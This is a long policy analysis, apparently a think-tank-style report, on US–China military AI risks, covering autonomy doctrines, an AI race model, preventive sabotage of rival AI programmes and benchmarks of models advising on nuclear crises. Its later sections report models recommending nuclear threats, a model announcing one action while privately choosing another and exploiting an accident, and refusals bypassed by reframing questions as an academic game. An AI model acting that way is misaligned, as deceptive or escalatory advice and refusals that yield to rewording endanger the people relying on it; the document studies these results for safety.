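Different safety priorities could turn an incident into a wider conflict if the two militaries give machines different amounts of freedom, don't know each other's limits, and judge each other's machines by their own rules. Under the Pentagon's directive, for instance, a commander might be able to switch on a drone boat, set limits on what it can attack, and then let it choose its targets. If the boat fired, a Chinese officer who thought human control meant approving each shot would conclude that an American had ordered the attack.

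China's public assurance that its weapons stay under human control could also make an accident look deliberate. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) raises the question of what would happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with another's. If a Chinese drone ship lost its data link and rammed an American one, China's assurance would give American officers a reason to think that someone had ordered the ramming.

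Only the second of the three premises is clearly true. China has not published a counterpart to the Pentagon's directive, so outsiders can't tell whether the PLA gives its machines more or less autonomy than the United States does. Qi argues in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that the two countries' positions are not fundamentally at odds in spirit.

The gap in wording is probably a minor danger by itself. Officers at sea would look at what the drone did and what came next, and probably wouldn't think about diplomatic wording. A collision followed by nothing else looks like an accident under any definition. The gap would matter more if a single act did serious damage, such as an underwater drone sinking a ship, because officers might not have time to see what came next.

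CNAS argues that exchanging views would help the two sides tell accidents from intended uses. Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, suggests breaking nuclear weapons systems down into steps and identifying the risks of each. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic, so the two governments would need to specify which steps a partial ban would cover.

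### Two sides in a hurry

Rushed testing also makes incidents more likely in the first place. If American officials think that China fields AI weapons after little testing, they may decide that they don't have time for long tests themselves. Chinese officials would see the Americans hurrying and decide the same, and each side's haste would then confirm the other's belief that its rival is rushing.

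Xiao describes the AI rivalry as a security dilemma, in which American export controls and investment limits, adopted in the name of national security, look to China like containment. Qi thinks the rivalry is worse than a security dilemma, because countries in one only want to keep what they have, whereas China and the United States both hope AI will change the balance in their favour. They could win the AI race and still end up less secure.

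#### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a race can lead careful people to take risks. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

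A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than a rival's win, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) exceeds 1.

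If the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. Each precaution makes the leader easier to overtake, so the leader stops adding precautions when one more would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to take more risk and overtake it. When the gap is small, the leader can take few precautions before reaching that point.

With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

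| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, less hostility between the teams makes the race much safer, but knowing more about each other makes it more dangerous. The second result may not apply to talks meant to move, as Bessent put it, "from opaque to more transparency", because the teams in the model can't make agreements or check each other's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and agreeing on common aims, and they point out that secrecy can get in the way. The safest things for the two governments to share are probably their testing methods and incident reports, which reveal less about who is ahead.

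The model is based on the assumption of a single finish line and an enormous prize for reaching it first. That is closer to Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" than to Chinese policy. Lu Chuanying, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, describes the American approach as concentrating resources on model breakthroughs, and the Chinese approach as spreading AI through the economy without betting on a single breakthrough. If that is right, China has less reason to cut corners to be first with a general-purpose model. It still has a reason to hurry with weapons, where Qi says neither side is willing to look weak.

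One objection is that, in the model itself, teams gain little by skimping on safety if skill matters much more than risk-taking. Without information about capabilities, two completely hostile teams choose full safety once μ reaches 2. RAND (2026) similarly argues that the value of AI in general to a country depends on how much is left after losses from accidents and misuse. For example, a drone that attacks its own side provides little advantage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a set of game models of the race to include shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

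There is some evidence that developers will slow down when they see a danger. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 after internal tests found "critical" cyber capabilities, Axios reported. But competition is more likely to make developers cut the tests that would reveal a danger than ignore one they already know about, and the PLA's deadlines of three to six months leave little time for such tests.

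### A Chinese model in someone else's hands

Suppose a criminal group downloads a Chinese open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down American hospitals. Investigators identify the model before they identify the group, and American officials conclude that Beijing carried out or allowed the attack.

The technical part of this story is plausible. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matches leading models on benchmarks, and anyone can download it. The American security company Frontier Security judged the model's cyber controls insufficient, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The maker of a downloaded model also can't see what people do with it. In 2025 Anthropic discovered that Chinese hackers were using its Claude model in a large cyber campaign. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening*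 (2026) points out that Anthropic could detect this only because the attack ran on its own platform, where its staff watch for abuse.

American officials already suspect links between Chinese AI companies and the state. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, likely with "Chinese government awareness", The Straits Times reported. China called the accusation groundless. People who believed it could easily believe that Beijing also knew about an attack that used one of these companies' models.

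Real attacks add to the confusion. In August, Taiwan reported an AI-assisted cyberattack and said it suspected China-linked groups. An Israeli company's analysis, cited by Just Security, found that the attackers' agents ran on open-source software. A third party could use similar tools against a similar target in the hope that China would be blamed.

The nationality of an AI model is poor evidence of who used it, and professional investigators know this. The hackers in a 2025 hacking campaign against about 30 organisations used an American model, but they were Chinese and state-sponsored, according to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank. AI agents did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. No serious observer concluded that Washington was behind the campaign. Investigators can also look at the servers, the stolen data and who benefits.

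A careful investigation would probably correct a mistaken belief that China ordered the attack, but politicians might speak before it finished. The other accusation, that China allowed the attack by letting companies publish dangerous models, could persist after any investigation because it would be partly true. China's draft export controls could strengthen this accusation, because if officials must license the release of the largest models, even automatically, Americans can say Beijing approved the model involved in the attack.

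The United States may be creating a similar problem for itself. A presidential memorandum of August 2026, described by Just Security, sets up a programme that lets private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The companies may treat a group as a legitimate target if American intelligence agencies can't clearly show that it has ties to a foreign government. The memorandum rules out operations likely to kill people or to count as a use of force, but it doesn't exclude AI agents. An American company's agents could therefore attack a group in China that turned out to work for the state, or spread from the group's servers to someone else's. Beijing would have good grounds for blaming Washington, because the federal government controls and oversees these operations.

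## Could fear of advanced AI lead one power to attack the other's programme?

A government might also deliberately attack a rival's AI programme because it feared what the programme was about to produce. This would be a preventive attack, in which a state uses force because it expects to be worse off if it waits. In a pre-emptive attack, the state thinks the enemy is about to strike. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AI race. The targets could include data centres, chip factories, the models themselves or the people who build them, and the methods range from missiles to subtle sabotage.

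A large, open attack by either the United States or China on the other's AI programme seems unlikely, mainly because both have nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage seems more plausible.

### Why a promise may not be enough

War is costly, so two rational governments should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and found essentially two reasons why rational states might fight anyway. The first is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff about them. The second is the commitment problem, which arises when a state can't bind itself to keep a bargain it will later want to break.

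The commitment problem can lead to preventive war. Suppose two countries share influence worth 100 points a year, and a war would settle their shares for good. Country A has a 70% chance of winning today, and war would cost each side the equivalent of 10 points a year. Fighting now is therefore worth 60 points a year to A and 20 to B, so both would prefer to split the points 65–35. (All these numbers are invented.)

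But B is building an AI system that will cut A's chance of winning to 20% next year. War would then be worth only 10 points a year to A, so B could reduce A's share to about 10 and A would have to accept it. Even if B gave A all 100 points this year, A would have only about 190 points after ten years, compared with 600 from fighting now. B would gladly promise to keep the 65–35 split, but A couldn't enforce the promise. Fearon argues that this inability to commit, rather than the growth in B's power alone, causes preventive war.

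*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. An American president could sincerely promise never to use such a system against China, but a later president might break the promise, and by then China might be too weak to respond.

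Governments don't always act on this logic. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to attack China's nuclear programme before its first test, and sounded out Moscow about helping. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb in October 1964. Attacking a Chinese programme today would be far more dangerous, because China can now hit American cities in return, which it couldn't do then. Still, Mueller points out that Japan's leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 out of desperation, because they thought the alternative was worse.

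### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, so it wouldn't try. The rivals could start with covert operations to spoil a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

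One objection is that this amounts to advocating attacks on other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, because states already have the means and motive to threaten each other's AI projects. They compare this to Cold War analysts who discussed nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. The reply is fair, but they also recommend ways to build a stable deterrence regime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doesn't count MAIM as a form of racing, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down.

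For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to work, each side must be able to see how far the other's AI programme has advanced, be able to sabotage it, and expect the retaliation to stay limited.

Visibility looks like the weakest of these. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show what the computers are training or how capable the result is. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and could easily misread what it saw. In the collection that includes Mueller's chapter, Sarah Kreps also sees the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the main danger, and thinks a faster and more open race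 might be safer. Miles Brundage objects in the same volume that speed makes developers cut corners.

But if superintelligence arrives through many small steps, as Mazarr expects, there may also be no moment at which the other side faces sudden defeat. Gradual progress would make MAIM harder to operate, but it would also make the panic that MAIM is supposed to prevent less likely.

Whether sabotage would work depends on the method. Data centres are vulnerable to bombs, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But Mazarr and two colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That is a strong objection to a bombing campaign, but a weaker one to the covert operations at the bottom of the MAIM ladder, which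 might need to reach only one company's training run. However, a company can usually restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, so an attacker may gain only a few weeks.

Strong defences could also undermine MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could probably block the attack. So MAIM could encourage a country to race to superintelligence in secret, which it was meant to discourage.

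The third condition is that retaliation stays limited. Mueller notes that the most symmetrical response, damaging the attacker's own AI sector, might not deter a country that was losing the race, because it would be giving up a weaker programme to destroy a stronger one. The victim would therefore have to threaten something worse, but a threat of war over a spoiled training run may not be credible, especially if the victim can't prove who did it. A nuclear power would presumably consider a nuclear response at some level of damage, but Mueller thinks nobody, including the victim, can be certain of that level in advance.

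Large attacks are therefore fairly easy to deter, while small ones are harder to deter but accomplish less. A government that got away with small attacks might keep attacking and escalate inadvertently, by crossing a threshold it didn't know about.

Mazarr's most basic criticism is that MAIM gets Cold War deterrence backwards. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because each side would still have had enough weapons to retaliate after being attacked, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM instead relies on each side being able to strike first.

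### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

The argument for attacking assumes that a rival with superintelligence could dominate everyone else. Fearon disputes this in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, arguing that to escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a country would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

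Destroying a country's nuclear forces in a first strike would mean finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work in an operation that nobody could test realistically, so even a superintelligent adviser couldn't reliably estimate the odds of success. The threatened country could also add decoys or cut its command systems off from outside networks. Fearon notes that a desperate country could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling in nuclear bombs, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

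North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's or China's, but even its small nuclear arsenal makes an invasion extremely dangerous. By the same reasoning, an AI-driven economic boom wouldn't allow either the United States or China to conquer the other.

This is a good argument against panic, but it has two limits. A leader who wrongly expected AI to make their country's nuclear forces useless might still attack. The argument also addresses fear of a dominant rival much better than fear of rogue AI, because nuclear weapons can deter a government but might not deter an AI system that had escaped from one. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act against humans on their own.

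### When a strike would pay

We can put the decision to attack into a simple formula. A strike pays if

(chance it succeeds) × (chance that waiting ends in disaster) × (loss in a disaster) > cost of the strike.

Suppose the loss is 100 and the strike costs 10, again with invented numbers. The left side of the formula is then:

| Feared chance of disaster | Strike has a 50% chance of success | Strike has a 20% chance of success |
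| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 30% | 15 | 6 |

A strike with a 50% chance of success is foolish if the leader puts the chance of disaster at 5%, but seems worthwhile at 30%. If the chance of success is only 20%, the strike isn't worth the loss of 10 it would bring unless the leader puts the chance of disaster above 50%.

"Success" here means preventing the disaster, which is much harder than destroying a building. A strike that only delayed the rival by a year would succeed only if the extra year prevented the disaster. It could also backfire by persuading the rival to rebuild in secret and work faster.

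The cost of a strike includes the risk of a wider war. If the strike carried a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would cost another 100, its expected cost would double to 20. The leader who feared a 30% chance of disaster would then no longer attack in any of these cases. Fearon's argument therefore gives two reasons against a strike, since nuclear weapons make a rival's AI less threatening and an attack more costly.

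#### The same fear makes an agreement more valuable

Frightened leaders also have more reason to negotiate. Suppose an agreement to limit AI has a 40% chance of preventing the disaster and costs 3, mostly in secrets that inspectors would learn. Compare it with the strike that has a 50% chance of success and costs 10:

| Feared chance of disaster | Net value of the strike | Net value of the agreement |
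| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −7.5 | −1 |
| 30% | 5 | 9 |
| 80% | 30 | 29 |

At 5%, the leader would neither strike nor seek an agreement. At 30%, both options are better than doing nothing, and the agreement is better than the strike. Above 70%, the strike becomes the better option, because a very frightened leader cares less about the drawbacks of each option and more about which is likelier to work. Greater fear of AI therefore favours talks up to a point, and beyond that it favours whatever seems most effective.

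That point could come at a fear of disaster below 70% if agreements become less reliable as AI advances. In the game-theoretic model in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, inspections deter less as rivals come to believe that AGI is close, because there is less time left to punish a cheat. If the agreement's chance of working fell from 40% to 20%, its net value at a 30% fear of disaster would drop from 9 to 3, below the strike's 5. This commitment problem is a strong reason to negotiate early.

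RAND also finds that a government can't prove it is complying if it can't see what its own companies are doing. Neither Chinese law nor US federal law generally requires a company to report a powerful model it keeps in-house, so neither government could prove very much today. RAND recommends first building ways to monitor companies, such as registries of computing power, audits of facilities and incident reporting.

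### RAND's games and models

Nobody knows what probabilities real leaders would put into the formula, but RAND has been using games to study what might push them towards an attack. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces one of these games, Breakwater, designed to explore when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

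RAND describes the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, which seems right. A game can suggest a chain of reasoning that leads to a strike, and analysts can then look for signs of that reasoning in real governments. But a game can't show how likely Xi or Trump would be to follow it.

Another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, provides a little more evidence. Players who saw an advantage in reaching AGI first favoured a more aggressive response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). The commitment problem would predict this, but those players may have been more hawkish to begin with.

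In Root's game model, the two countries' incentives lead to mutual sabotage (the "dominant equilibrium") unless shared dangers give them enough reason to cooperate. According to RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025), AGI is likely to raise tensions but also to give both governments reasons to avoid an unwanted war.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. It recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons. In the podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger blames some of the instability on "self-induced fears" about what AGI will do. If he is right, American officials who repeat that the winner takes everything are making both Beijing and Washington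 think disaster is more likely.

### What would reassure each government?

The steps that would reassure Chinese leaders depend on what they fear. If they mainly feared rogue AI, American companies could help by sharing test results and showing that they could shut their models down. If they mainly feared American dominance, the same evidence could alarm them more, because an AI system that reliably obeys the US government is a better weapon than one that doesn't. In that case, they would care more about limits on how the United States used AI, or about being allowed to catch up.

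Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. A government that believed this would be the hardest to reassure, because it would be satisfied only if the rival didn't build the system or if both countries had some control over it.

The public evidence suggests that Beijing worries more about a rival's dominance than about losing control of AI, although it is unclear what the leadership believes. Chen Yixin's list of risks included technological monopoly but not loss of control. The Straits Times reported that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up, and quoted George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, who said China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. Kimmel cites a Chinese state media article accusing the United States of conflating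 AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The Qiushi essay expressed both fears, warning about human survival and complaining about export controls.

Even so, Chinese leaders may see little reason to attack. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as building the best model. Mueller points out that a fast follower would rather spy on American laboratories than attack them, because an attack would destroy what it hoped to copy.

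This could change if Chinese leaders became convinced that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that Beijing might then move against Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes the advanced chips that American AI developers use. China has wanted Taiwan for decades for other reasons, so fear of AI would add to an existing motive. But it could matter a great deal if Chinese leaders were undecided about whether to act.

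American fears are also mixed. Amodei, who called a Chinese lead a "grave danger", is afraid of rogue AI as well, so evidence that Chinese companies could control their models would ease only one of his worries. Trump talks mostly about winning, so better Chinese safety testing would do little to reassure him. He would want to know that China wasn't about to overtake the United States. Amodei doesn't speak for the government, but its limits on chip exports already reflect the fear of a Chinese lead. These limits let the United States slow China down without attacking it, though they also feed Beijing's fear of American dominance.

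CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, recommends that the US government rehearse when and how it might block a Chinese AGI project. If China made a surprise breakthrough, Stokes says, the government should consider extreme options, including preventive military strikes on data centres. But the report also finds that AGI isn't the main goal of China's AI community, that its arrival might be hard to observe, and that having it wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance. These findings weaken the case for a strike, but a Chinese official who read the report might still focus on the strike option.

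Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, while hiding, dispersing and hardening their own. That would help a government that feared an attack, but not one that feared the other side's AI. Mueller mentions the opposite possibility, that the United States could reassure China by deliberately leaving its own AI infrastructure open to attack. In principle this would ease the commitment problem, because China could still stop the American programme if Washington broke its word. But it would also make sabotage easier, and it is hard to imagine any American president agreeing to it.

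## What do experiments with AI models in simulated crises show?

RAND's games had people play national leaders. Other researchers have given that role to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to test whether a model advising a government might push it towards war. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built two of the main tests with Scale AI, an American company that evaluates models. Just before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* argued that Chinese models, "particularly DeepSeek", show worrying escalatory tendencies.

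The published results give this claim only weak support. Two Chinese models were the most escalatory in the latest test, but another was the least. There is much better evidence that models of every origin give unstable advice.

### Early experiments

In one of the first experiments, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model play eight countries, in scenarios that began with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear use, and that Rivera's team found no pattern that would have let them predict it.

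Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Those models are several generations old, but the comparison is still useful because neither of the CSIS tests includes human answers.

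### The foreign-policy benchmark

CSIS and Scale AI used multiple-choice questions, which are easier to repeat than games. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then swapped in different countries to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void, but its neighbour considers the matter settled. The model must advise the first country to accept the border or send troops to occupy the disputed land.

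Alibaba's Qwen2 chose force almost 45% of the time on escalation questions with two options. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1 also chose it more than 40% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were closer to 15%. So two of the three most escalatory models were American. Qwen2 was the only Chinese model among the seven tested, so the benchmark is a poor basis for claims about Chinese models in general. CSIS places DeepSeek, which the paper doesn't cover, just behind the top three.

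Some questions offered a third option, threatening force. On those questions, Gemini mostly chose threats, while Qwen2 and the smaller Llama still chose force far more often than the other models. The larger Llama was much less escalatory than the smaller one, so two models from the same company could differ as much as models from different countries.

All seven models date from 2024, and newer ones have superseded them. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

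### The nuclear benchmark

CSIS's May article also cited a follow-up study, then unpublished, of seven American and Chinese models. In its crisis scenarios, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time, and DeepSeek and Qwen each recommended threatening to use them about 20% of the time. These two models were also the most likely to advise countries to build nuclear weapons.

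The figures published in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) are quite different. The study tested eight models between July and October 2026 and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed country and had five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using nuclear weapons. In one version, the model advises the United States after Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal.

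The table shows how often each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons, and how often it gave the same answer all five times the researchers asked a question.

| Model | All countries | Advising China | Advising the US | Same answer five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 (Chinese) | 22.9% | 19.6% | 12.6% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Chinese) | 20.3% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3 (Chinese) | 15.5% | 13.5% | 12.1% | 37% |
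| GPT-5.2 (American) | 15.1% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (American) | 13.2% | 8.7% | 9.9% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (American) | 9.9% | 9.2% | 8.2% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (American) | 9.7% | 10.7% | 5.5% | 36% |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Chinese) | 8.3% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 49% |

Nearly all of these answers were threats. DeepSeek recommended actual nuclear use in 0.75% of its answers, below Gemini's 1.9%, the highest rate. DeepSeek still recommended nuclear threats about 20% of the time, but Qwen did so only about 15% of the time, much like GPT-5.2. The earlier finding about building nuclear weapons also did not recur. Every model advised against building them about 99% of the time or more, and no two models differed significantly.

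It's unclear why the figures changed so much. The team may have changed the scenarios, the models or both. But the 10% figure for DeepSeek is no longer a good one to cite, because the same team's published study found less than 1%.

DeepSeek, Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models than the ones tested, and results for one version may not hold for the next.

### Do Chinese models stand out?

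GLM and DeepSeek stand out in the nuclear benchmark, but ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, was the least escalatory of the eight models. The first column averages about 17% for the four Chinese models and 12% for the four American ones. If we labelled four of the eight models "Chinese" at random, that group would lead by at least as much in 8 of the 70 possible groupings, or about 11%, so the gap is weak evidence of a national difference. Jensen and colleagues decline to pool the models by country because the comparison would mix up the effect of a model's origin with the effects of its size, age and safety training.

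The PLA would probably consult a Chinese model and the Pentagon an American one, and that comparison is more worrying. DeepSeek and GLM chose nuclear options in 19% to 20% of answers when advising China, whereas Claude and GPT-5.2 did so in 8% to 10% when advising the United States. But ERNIE, another Chinese model the PLA could use, did so in only 6% when advising China, so the choice of model matters more than the country it comes from.

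Models can also be aggressive on one subject and cautious on another. On arms control, GLM and Gemini most often refused to cooperate, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated most often. Each pair included one Chinese and one American model.

The best evidence that models differ by country of origin comes from *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), which simulated a dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. The paper estimated the priorities behind eight models' choices and found a systematic difference in how Chinese and Western models weighed power. This difference doesn't make the Chinese models more dangerous, since only three models ever reached a peaceful American acquisition and DeepSeek was the most prominent of them.

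In a small test published on a personal blog, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), one American model showed a national bias. The model had to decide whether to strike a missile battery, knowing that the strike would save 1,000 of its own civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 trials when playing the United States, but never struck the United States in 12 trials when playing China, although only the country names had changed. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, didn't show this bias, and the Chinese model Kimi struck most of the time whatever the victims' nationality.

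### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Single questions can't show how a crisis builds over time. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

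In 20 of 21 war games played by AI models, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones meant for the battlefield, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to imitate an accident. No model made even a minimal concession, and after a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

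GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. If the result holds, a model that looked cautious in a test without a deadline could become much more aggressive when leaders had only minutes to decide whether to launch.

The simulated accidents caused the same confusion that governments might face after an AI accident, because only the player whose move had changed knew the change was accidental. After one of its accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an opportunity.

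Payne's games included no Chinese models, so they can't show whether Chinese models would behave differently. The games also don't establish that language models are generally prone to escalate. In the English-language scenarios of *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI escalation.

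### How the question changes the answer

Small changes to a prompt, the text a user gives a model, can greatly change the model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of a conflict and changed only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The CSIS benchmarks used only English, but PLA officers would presumably ask in Chinese.

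Touchent also found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A chatbot's refusal therefore offers little protection against someone who rewords the question.

The wording of the prompt affected models from both countries. All eight models in Adl and Williams' simulation became more escalatory when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion, and stressing international law brought them back close to their usual level. In the nuclear benchmark, DeepSeek gave nuclear answers 8 percentage points more often when the prompt added that the country's survival was at stake and that some advisers wanted a strategic nuclear strike. The same additions raised the rate by 4 points for both GPT-5.2 and GLM.

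The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. Across the eight models, all five answers to a crisis prompt agreed only 43% of the time. DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42% of the crisis prompts. An officer who asked DeepSeek only once might get a confident recommendation to threaten nuclear war and not know that it could have recommended something else on the next try.

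Another problem is that forced-choice results have to be compared with chance. With two options, random answers would favor force 50% of the time, so Qwen2's 45% is less remarkable than it sounds. In the nuclear benchmark, two of the five options were nuclear, so random answers would be nuclear 40% of the time. Every model was well below that rate.

Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it for 19% of the crisis questions and 14 of 24 arms-control questions. In all 14, they suggested cooperating if certain conditions were met, which the original options didn't allow. Real advisers can also suggest waiting or asking for more information. Some simulations offer more choices like these. In the US–China–Taiwan simulation in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), for example, the American player can phone Chinese officials or lift tariffs.

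### From a chatbot's answer to a commander's decision

A public chatbot's answers are a poor guide to what a military system would recommend, because a military could retrain the model, give it secret documents and tell it to follow national doctrine. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system set up this way may behave differently and needs its own tests. However, the PLA has requested DeepSeek models and set short deadlines, so some units may use models close to the public versions. In that case, the results from public models would be a good reason to test the system before anyone relies on it.

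"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in The News International's *AI and nuclear war*, but he noted that chatbots already advise human strategists. It is unclear how much this advice would affect a commander, and the danger is that people defer to it.

Suppose a commander would threaten nuclear use only if a model recommended it. The numbers here are invented:

| | Model recommends a threat in 10% of crises | Model recommends a threat in 20% of crises |
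| --- | --- | --- |
| Commander follows the advice 5% of the time | 0.5% chance of a threat | 1% |
| Commander follows the advice 90% of the time | 9% | 18% |

A commander who is sceptical of the more escalatory model's advice would be much less likely to make a nuclear threat than one who defers to the less escalatory model. Training officers to question a model's advice could therefore reduce the risk more than switching models. Deference could also reduce the risk if it led a rash commander to follow a model's more cautious advice.

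These experiments don't show how deferential real commanders would be. Jensen and colleagues leave the effect on human decisions to future research.

### Testing before deployment

CSIS proposes that the two governments agree to test any AI system that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions before using it. The tests would check whether the system:

- leans towards escalation
- treats countries differently
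- makes things up when information is uncertain
- gives in to manipulative prompts
- leaves the decision to people

The two countries could use common benchmarks without sharing model weights, source code or classified data, which makes the proposal fairly practical. It would be useful even if Chinese and American models were equally likely to escalate.

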